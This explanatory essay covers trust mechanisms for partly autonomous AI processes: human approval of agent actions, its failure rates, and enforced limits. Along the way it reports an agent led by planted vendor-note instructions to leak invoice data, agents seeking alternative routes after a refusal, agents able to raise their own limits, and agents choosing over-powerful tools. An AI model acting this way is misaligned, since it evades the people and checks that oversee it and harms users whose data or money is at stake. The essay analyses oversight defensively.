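# Trust mechanisms for partly autonomous AI processes

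## What changes when people step back from a process

Organisations now hand AI systems whole sequences of work, such as reading a request, looking up records, choosing a response and carrying it out. A trust mechanism is an arrangement that gives people grounds for relying on the results. When a person does the work with AI help, the mechanism is simply that the person checks the result before anyone else depends on it. When the AI does most of the work and the person checks only part of it, or none, people need other mechanisms, mainly limits on what the system can do, measurements of how well it has done, and rules for handing difficult cases back to a person.

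Process autonomy is the degree to which a process runs without people taking part in its steps. In a partly autonomous process, the AI carries out most steps, and people still approve, watch or take over some steps.

### One refund desk, three arrangements

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI to decide 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $80 each. If the AI gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100 wrong decisions a month, on requests worth about $8,000 out of a total of $800,000. In each of these, the shop either pays someone it should have refused or refuses someone it should have paid.

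Suppose a person leads the process. The AI reads each request, pulls up the order and drafts an answer, and a clerk reads the draft before paying or refusing. The AI still gets 100 drafts wrong, but a wrong draft reaches a customer only if the clerk misses the error, so a customer who trusts the shop's answer is trusting the clerk.

In the partly autonomous version, the AI settles ordinary requests by itself. Of 10,000 requests a month, the clerk might review 500, either because they are large or because the AI cannot match them to an order. The other 9,500 go out without human review. If there were 100 errors spread evenly across all requests, the clerk would see 5 and the other 95 would take effect. Reviewing those 500 is therefore a poor use of the clerk's time unless they contain far more than their share of the errors or the money.

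When the AI leads, it settles all 10,000 claims and the owner looks at the totals at the end of the month. All 100 errors take effect. Some lead to complaints, but these are mostly about wrongful refusals, because customers who were wrongly paid have no reason to write in. An owner who judges by complaints will therefore miss the wrongful payments.

The AI is equally good in all three versions. The difference is who could notice an error and whether they could do so before the money moved.

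People often step back from a process because checking has become the slowest part, not only because they have come to trust the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026) reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, human code review became the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Similarly, if the AI at the refund desk drafts an answer in seconds, the clerk's reading becomes the slowest step, and the shop has a reason to stop having the clerk read the drafts, whether or not anyone has measured the error rate.

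### Trust and trustworthiness

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) opens its chapter on trust with Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) builds on that definition and distinguishes trust, the willingness of a person or institution to rely on a system in a given context, from trustworthiness, the properties of the system that justify relying on it.

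Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Suppose the shop's owner has stopped worrying after a quiet first month. The supplier then updates the model, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, which means 500 wrong decisions a month. The owner keeps trusting the AI until complaints pile up, even though it is no longer trustworthy. Trust can also be missing when the AI is good enough for the job. Suppose it gets 1% of cases wrong where the clerks used to get 3% wrong, but a manager with bad memories of an earlier system still has staff redo every case. Engin explains such cases by arguing that a technically sound system can fail to win trust when the governance around it is missing. Perhaps nobody has shown the manager the error rates, or nobody would take responsibility if they turned out to be false.

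How much people rely on automation is a poor guide to how much they trust it. In Lee and See's account, as the National Academies summarise it, trust is one of several things that lead a person to rely on automation, alongside self-confidence and workload. A shop clerk with hundreds of AI drafts to review in a day may approve them all because the queue is long, and the shop's records would look the same if the clerk had approved them out of confidence in the AI.

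Trust calibration aims to match people's trust in a system to what it can actually do. Researchers have often described it as a prerequisite for good joint performance, but the National Academies report conflicting results, including several studies in which calibration alone was not enough. Chiou and Lee (2021), quoted in the report, partly explain this by arguing that calibration makes no difference if the person and the automation do well and badly on the same cases. For example, a clerk who falls for the same forged receipts as the AI gains nothing from knowing its exact error rate. Chiou and Lee also argue that people may reasonably rely on an AI that does a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important. The shop therefore has to consider both how the AI compares with the clerk and what the clerk would do with the freed time.

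How much evidence is enough to trust a process also depends on whether people review its work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent (software built around an AI model that takes actions as well as producing text) that writes a patch to fix a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the patch mainly has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it doesn't. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the damage a subtle mistake could do before anyone noticed it in production also matters, as does the agent's consistency, because it will make the next such decision unsupervised. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it seems right, and it means that a system's trustworthiness has to be judged separately for each job. For example, a 1%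 error rate may be acceptable for drafts but too high for payments that nobody checks.

### Who acts, who decides, who answers

Engin's paper, revised in March 2026, sets out a framework called Human-AI Governance, which describes arrangements between people and AI along three dimensions. Process autonomy concerns how much human involvement the execution requires. Decision authority concerns who is entitled to make the decision, whoever carries out the steps. Accountability concerns who answers for the outcome.

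Process autonomy and decision authority often rise and fall together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a system can have much of one and little of the other. Engin's example is fraud detection in finance. Competition pushes many institutions to let AI systems run the detection with little human involvement, while regulation keeps tight limits on what the systems may decide.

The refund desk can show the same split. If the AI reads the request, checks the order history and prepares a verdict with nobody present, but only the clerk can refuse a customer, process autonomy is high and the AI has little decision authority. If a clerk starts every case by hand, enters the data and watches each step, but company policy makes the AI's verdict final, process autonomy is low and the AI has full decision authority. In both cases, the shop remains accountable to an unhappy customer.

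Engin sees the central problem as mismatches, where a system acts at length though nobody has given it the right to decide, or makes decisions that bind people while nobody answers for them. Engin also notes that people who keep decision authority often rely on the output of an opaque process. A clerk who may overrule the AI but no longer opens the cases has only formal authority. When autonomy, authority and accountability all drift towards the AI together, Engin treats the drift itself as something to watch, since there may be nobody checking each of them separately.

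### How researchers grade autonomy

Engineers were defining degrees of automation long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each of which designers can automate to a different degree. At a refund desk, for example, the AI might fetch the order by itself but only suggest whether to grant the refund.

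A coarser set of terms is more widely used. A person in the loop has to act before the process can continue. A person on the loop watches a process that runs by itself and can step in. When the person is out of the loop, the process runs without their action or supervision. These terms don't fit the partly autonomous refund desk well, because the clerk is in the loop for 500 cases and at best on the loop for the other 9,500. Engin objects to fixed categories partly for reasons like this.

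Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. Their main point is that developers choose this level. They can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

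To show that the user's role is a real choice, Feng and colleagues vary only that role and keep the model, its tools and the request the same. In their example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any point. As a consultant, the user comments and asks for changes but may have no way to take control. Two further roles, approver and observer, leave the user progressively less to do. The paper also proposes that an outside body issue certificates describing an agent's behavior to others.

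Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance rather than as a design choice. Assessing a capacity requires testing the agent, while identifying a design choice requires looking at its permissions and interface. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

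*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, 2026) proposes separate scales for what an agent can do and what the organisation permits it to do in a particular deployment. Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the maximum autonomy they can allow. They then choose a level at or below that maximum by considering the potential impact, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable, and what would limit the harm from a failure. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the application needs a redesign. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task but still need approval. In its case study, a data-engineering agent with a high capability rating was deliberately assigned a lower autonomy level.

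| Level | User's role in Feng and colleagues | Person's part under allowed autonomy in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs, with help on request | "Hands on": calls the agent for single tasks |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares planning and work, can take over | "Instructions on": asks for advice, carries out every action |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent plans and works | "Eyes on": supervises actions, with approval, reversal or mitigation as protection |
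| 4 | Approver: steps in for high-consequence matters | "Mind on": sets goals and limits, handles exceptions |
| 5 | Observer: watches, with an emergency stop | "Mind off": sets policy before operation begins |

The levels do not match exactly across schemes. At level 2, an agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme already does part of the work, while one in Zheng and colleagues' scheme only gives advice. The larger change in the ExxonMobil scale comes between levels 3 and 4, where people stop supervising steps and rely on goals and constraints they wrote beforehand. After this change, failures come more often from a bad specification than from a mistake in execution. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at levels 1 to 3.

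Much of that scale depends on reversibility. Their clear cases are a coding agent's change to a source-control repository, which a developer can undo, and a command to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can. The refund desk falls in between. The shop can reverse a wrong refusal by paying later, but it will struggle to recover a wrong payment. By the shop's standard, the AI should be free to refuse refunds but need approval to pay them, which is close to the opposite of what customers would choose. The test therefore has to specify for whom an action is reversible.

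### From supervision to limits and measurements

Engin argues that as a process becomes more autonomous, the mechanisms of trust have to change from direct supervision to boundary enforcement and performance monitoring. Direct supervision means that a person checks each action or output before it takes effect, as when a clerk reviews every draft. Boundary enforcement means setting technical limits in advance on what the process can do. For example, a payment system might reject any refund larger than the price of the order, even if the AI approved it. Performance monitoring means judging the process by its results after it has acted, usually on a sample. Engin also expects oversight to become exception-based, with defined triggers for human intervention. This requires escalation, in which the process stops and hands a case to a person.

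A clerk who reviews a refund checks that particular refund, while limits and monitoring provide different kinds of assurance. A limit restricts the worst refund. A cap at the order price will stop a $5,000 payout on an $80 order but let every ordinary wrong $80 payment through. Monitoring tracks refunds on average and can reveal that the error rate has risen from 1% to 3%, though only after the money has gone. Good limits and good measurements can justify relying on the process as a whole, but they give nobody a reason to believe that one particular customer got the right answer. Most people would accept losing the individual check for $80 refunds, but it is much less obvious that they should when a single wrong case can kill someone.

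Engin describes a "direct to indirect supervision" threshold, where people stop supervising an operation directly and rely on more indirect oversight. In this framework, a threshold is a point on a continuous scale where the existing way of governing a system is no longer sufficient and a different kind has to take over. Engin says that indirect supervision should include clearly defined operating boundaries, real-time monitoring that flags when the system approaches them, periodic comprehensive reviews, and a way to intervene that keeps ultimate control with people. Engin's example is patient monitoring in intensive care, where systems work within defined limits and flag exceptions.

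The crossing at the refund desk is easy to date because it happens on the day the first refund goes out unread. But the desk crosses only for one class of cases, since the clerk still reads the 500 refund. A shop could cross the line for small refunds in March and never for large ones, or it could go back. Engin insists that movement runs in both directions and that more autonomy is a choice about governance, not a natural next stage.

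Engin's framework is conceptual, and its thresholds are hypotheses for others to test. Engin built it from research on automation, AI regulation and trust, and collected no new data. Engin says the framework's most significant limitation is the lack of longitudinal validation, meaning studies that follow real deployments over time, and acknowledges that validated measures of authority, autonomy and accountability do not yet exist.

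The thesis also combines two claims that deserve different degrees of confidence. The first is that organisations turn to limits and measurement when they can no longer check everything, which is very plausible because they have few other options. The second is that limits and measurement then provide what the checking used to provide. This is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between refunds, software, medicine and vehicles.

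### The middle stage is current practice

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is rated "collaborates" or higher, but none of the work Anthropic measured is fully autonomous.

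*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At 3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. This level clearly describes a partly autonomous process. At 5, the AI works end to end with little or no human involvement.

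The 26% figure needs careful interpretation. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages, and said in its post that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The share of tasks above a cut-off can also jump after a small improvement if many tasks sit just below it, so the rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as capable or as trustworthy. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees.

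Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any given moment on the internal platform Anthropic uses most. No staff could read every action by that many agents before it took effect, so a person who approves their outputs is approving the result of a long chain of steps, most of which no one has seen.

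## Direct supervision: a person approves each action

The simplest way to keep people in charge of an AI process is to require a person's approval for each action. The AI proposes an action, such as paying a refund or deleting a file. Software shows a person a description of the action and runs it only if the person approves. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, often pause mid-task to ask permission for the next command.

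### What an approval depends on

Approval gives other people a reason to trust the result only if the reviewer understands the action, has time to judge it, is free to refuse it, and can still stop it.

It is hard to ensure that the person approving an action understands it, because the danger may lie outside the action shown on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the file name is ordinary and the agent has permission to send files, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

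Hossain and colleagues tested how much the description matters by having 80 volunteers each approve or refuse 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
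| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, which also roughly doubled the time they took. It is uncertain whether assembling the facts helps further. The adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best interface, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they had far more reason to be suspicious than a clerk whose AI is wrong 1% of the time.

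People who are formally free to refuse an action may be unable to do so in practice, for example if a shop judges its clerks by how many cases they close per hour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. An agent that is refused one command may therefore reach the same result with another.

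Finally, the action that runs has to be the one the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Wang (2026) showing that the two can differ. Their design rechecks an action if its details change after review.

### The cost of reviewing everything

The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a check stops. Together with the volume of work and the AI's error rate, it determines how many errors take effect:

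errors that get through = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The cost of the review doesn't depend on the catch rate at all:

labour = volume × minutes per review

If the clerks at the refund desk spend two minutes on each of the month's 10,000 drafts, the review takes 333 hours, about two full-time jobs. Clerks who catch 90% of the 100 errors let 10 through and spend 3.7 hours of review per error caught, while clerks who catch only 14% let 86 through and spend almost 24 hours per error caught.

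The shop can easily count the hours, but it can't calculate the catch rate from its records, because they include only the errors the clerks noticed. To measure the catch rate, someone has to give the clerks known errors to review and count how many they stop.

### An experiment with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people using Claude Code, its coding agent, would approve a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the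 command.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a program that approves or blocks each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

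The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%. Having a person review commands in this way after the automated check would therefore have added very little.

Anthropic had an interest in the experiment's outcome, because it sells the product that contains the automated check and published the result in the post that announced the check as the default setting. An independent group would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the exact figures.

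The testers were also not working on their own projects. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, although they might also be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Some testers may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage, and if so, approving the command was not careless.

Another problem is that the published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false stops, where a check blocks a harmless action. A program that blocked every action would score 100% on this test, even though it would be useless.

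The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic attributes the fall to longer sessions but doesn't explain in its post how the timing of the command was chosen. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall would be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

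I would still expect the main finding to survive a better experiment in some form, because the gap is so large.

If people caught dangerous commands three times as often on their own projects, they would catch 41% of them, and more than half would still run.

### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

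An approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers catch errors, since most of the actions they review are probably harmless. Suppose clerks at a refund desk review 10,000 drafts, 100 of which contain errors, and refuse 300, for an approval rate of 97%. If those 300 include all 100 errors, the clerks have a catch rate of 100%, with 200 false stops. If they refused 300 drafts at random, they would catch about 3 errors.

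People's settings are better evidence, because someone who turns the prompts off can't be reading them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control a computer). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover programs that can run any code, so in practice they allow almost everything.

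When reviewers approve some prompts without reading them, the process catches fewer errors, however careful the remaining reviews are. If the clerks catch 90% of the errors in the drafts they read but approve a quarter of all drafts unread, the overall catch rate falls to 67.5%, and 32 or 33 of every 100 errors get through instead of 10.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this behaviour to the prompts themselves. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

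Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk may not be enough to change the habit. The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and it can't establish causation.

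### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users can evidently say no to Claude in some situations. According to Anthropic, they reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The figures don't establish that people catch more errors when they review plans. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to prefer an alternative to a harmless command. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. To compare catch rates, researchers would have to plant known errors in both, but Anthropic's experiment included them only in single commands.

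Plans also tend to give the approver more information than prompts for single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans are among the most informative things agents show for approval, while the common prompt for a single command is one raw line. The 39% may therefore be due as much to better descriptions as to the size of the decision.

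An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a sensible plan to total the invoices and send the totals to the auditor, but the planted instructions changed what the agent did afterwards. Approving plans is a reasonable way to check what the agent intends to do, but something else has to check that it follows the plan.

### Automation bias and rare errors

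Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

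When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a usable product should be, so these figures don't predict error rates in hospitals. But they show that skilled people may fail to correct a mistake they would have avoided on their own. A clerk who reads the AI's verdict before the customer's request is in a similar position.

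People also seem to defer more to AI output when it is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for direct supervision because a second opinion is often most valuable in difficult cases.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no evidence of automation bias in two experiments. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

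These results are compatible with the mammogram study because the two studies made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert, while Dratsch and colleagues compared people's performance with correct and incorrect suggestions. People could defer too much to both algorithms and experts. Selective deference may be the more worrying pattern in a supervisor. A clerk who approves wrongful refusals mainly when the customer fits a stereotype could have a respectable average catch rate and still fail one group of customers badly.

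The rarity of errors creates a separate problem. Older research on vigilance found that people watching for brief signals miss a larger share of them when they are rare. The effect also occurs with images that stay in view, as an approval prompt does until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes it for X-ray images, which remain visible until the reader moves on. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%.

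Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, where about 1% of cases were then positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half were positive, and missed 12% of the cancers. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the misses in the clinic, because the radiologists did better in the laboratory, where no patient's treatment depended on them.

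If the same effect holds for approvals, supervisors will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose the refund AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the clerks' catch rate falls from 88% to 70% because errors have become rare. Customers are better off, but the number of errors getting through only halves, from 60 to 30, although the AI makes a fifth as many. Each error caught now takes nearly five hours of review instead of about 45 minutes, and an owner who looks at that figure will be tempted to end the review.

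### When output outgrows review

An AI can also produce more work than the available people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them) from January 2024 to April 2026.

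The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about 50%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

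A simple calculation from these figures suggests that the number of pull requests at the company with a substantive human review grew by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

Despite the lost review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes the company later reversed, or in follow-up fixes after AI-written changes. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the lost review may have been catching little, or the damage may not have appeared yet. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

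Evidence from public software projects is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Human review rates generally fell as signs of AI automation increased. Pull requests (proposed code changes) with traceable AI use had a lower review rate than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment, so the share without any human check is probably lower.

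### The case for better supervision

Defenders of direct supervision can reply that most of these reviewers faced too many prompts with too little information, and that nobody measured how well they did. An organisation can change these conditions, most obviously by asking reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of this kind for running scientific computing jobs. By default, its agents can read logs and edit files within the user's project without asking. They need approval to submit any job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change might alter the agents' permissions. The user therefore sees fewer prompts, and a larger share of them matter.

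Suppose the refund clerks review only 500 of the 10,000 requests, spend ten minutes on each and catch 90% of the errors they see. That would take 83 hours a month instead of 333. If the 500 requests contain 16 of the 100 errors, the clerks would stop about 14, as many as they would by reviewing everything at a 14% catch rate. A random draw of 500 would contain about 5 errors, and the clerks would stop 4 or 5 of them, so a selection rule would only have to find errors at about three times the random rate.

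Another option is to plant test cases. Airport systems already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags and tell screeners when they have found one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students searching for a rare letter among similar ones. Adding trials with a known target and feedback improved detection in the real trials. But in an experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the planted trials contained it. If this carries over to refunds, planting forged receipts will help clerks spot forged receipts but do little to help them spot duplicate claims.

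Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was giving searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

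Planted cases are useful even if they don't make anyone more attentive, because they measure the catch rate. If the shop adds 100 known errors to a month's drafts, the clerks need a little over three extra hours to review them. If the clerks stop 60, the shop can estimate a catch rate of 60% for errors of that kind, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. The shop must also make sure it never pays out the planted refunds.

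Reviewers also need protected time, but that alone is unlikely to be enough. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect of rarity. In Anthropic's experiment, even the testers who met the dangerous command early in a session approved it about 83% of the time, so shorter sessions would not have solved the problem. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. This would at least stop managers from rewarding volume while review declines unnoticed.

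Anthropic still advises users to personally review any high-stakes changes Claude makes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. That advice is consistent with its experiment, which measured people answering one prompt among many. The 13.6% figure does not estimate how well a specialist would review a single database command if they spent ten minutes on it and knew what the database holds and who relies on it.

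## Boundary enforcement: limits set before the process runs

Boundary enforcement makes some bad actions impossible before the process runs, whereas a reviewer who approves actions one at a time has to recognise each bad one. At the refund desk, the shop makes a judgement once, when it chooses a limit, and the software then applies that limit to every case.

When limits are set before the process runs, customers and owners rely on whoever chose them to have thought of the right cases, and on the software to apply them every time.

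### Enforced limits and written instructions

An enforced limit holds even when the AI tries to cross it. Suppose the shop writes "never refund more than $200" in the AI's prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. The model will usually comply. But if it misreads a case, or a customer's message persuades it to make an exception, a larger refund still goes through. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, call such guardrails probabilistic and note that agents can ignore them in unusual or hostile conditions. A rule in a staff handbook is no stronger, because the payment software doesn't apply it.

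To enforce the rule, the shop has to have the payment service, not the model, compare each amount with $200. It must also give the AI no other way to pay and no access to the setting that holds the limit. The last condition is easy to miss, but an agent that can edit its own limit can raise it. Some organisations have a second AI model judge each action before it reaches the payment service, but that model's verdicts can vary, unlike the result of comparing two numbers.

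Operating systems have long enforced limits set before a program runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of SELinux, a security system for Linux. Administrators write a policy that specifies which requests a program may make to the operating system. SELinux refuses any other request, whatever the reason for the request.

### What an organisation can limit

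The most basic limit is on access to data and tools. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task requires. The refund AI needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to change prices or see full card numbers. The database or tool enforces the limit by checking the agent's credentials and rejecting any request they don't permit.

Few organisations come close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. It also cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. An organisation therefore can't give an agent broad access and expect it to use only what it needs.

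Narrow access is easiest to arrange for an agent with one job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts agents built for a fixed set of tasks, which have only the relevant tools, with general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. For general-purpose agents, someone has to work out what access each new task requires, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes writing these policies as an unsolved problem. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to restrict, because the same mouse click could confirm a refund or delete an account, whereas a tool called "issue refund" has a clear meaning that software can check.

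Limits on amounts and rates belong in the service that carries out the action. A payment service can refuse a refund above a set size, or hold it for a clerk, and can stop paying once the day's total reaches a cap. One service has to track the total for all copies of the refund AI, because ten copies with separate $30,000 daily caps could together pay out $300,000.

An organisation can also restrict where and under what conditions a process runs, for example to domestic orders or to a test copy of a database. Software checks the conditions before each case and, if they don't hold, refuses to start or hands the case over. The conditions can concern permission as well as ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can physically move through a crowded hospital corridor, although hospital policy forbids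 this at certain hours.

A reversibility limit allows the process to take only actions that someone can undo. Any other action is either unavailable to the process or waits for a person. A source-control system enforces this limit for code by keeping every earlier version. The shop could partly enforce it by having the payment service hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, but the hold is only useful if somebody looks at the refunds in that time.

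Finally, permissions can expire. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) recommends that any extra rights an agent receives for an action end when the action is complete. The system that issues the credentials enforces this, so the agent's next request fails. IT departments also limit changes to agreed hours, called change windows. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists these among the controls that still apply when an AI model proposes the changes. Tuan and Sanyal propose that an agent's certification also have an expiry date, and that it become void whenever the agent's code, model or rules change. At the refund desk, the second rule would have forced a new test after the supplier's update, which raised the error rate from 1% to 5%.

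### The operating envelope

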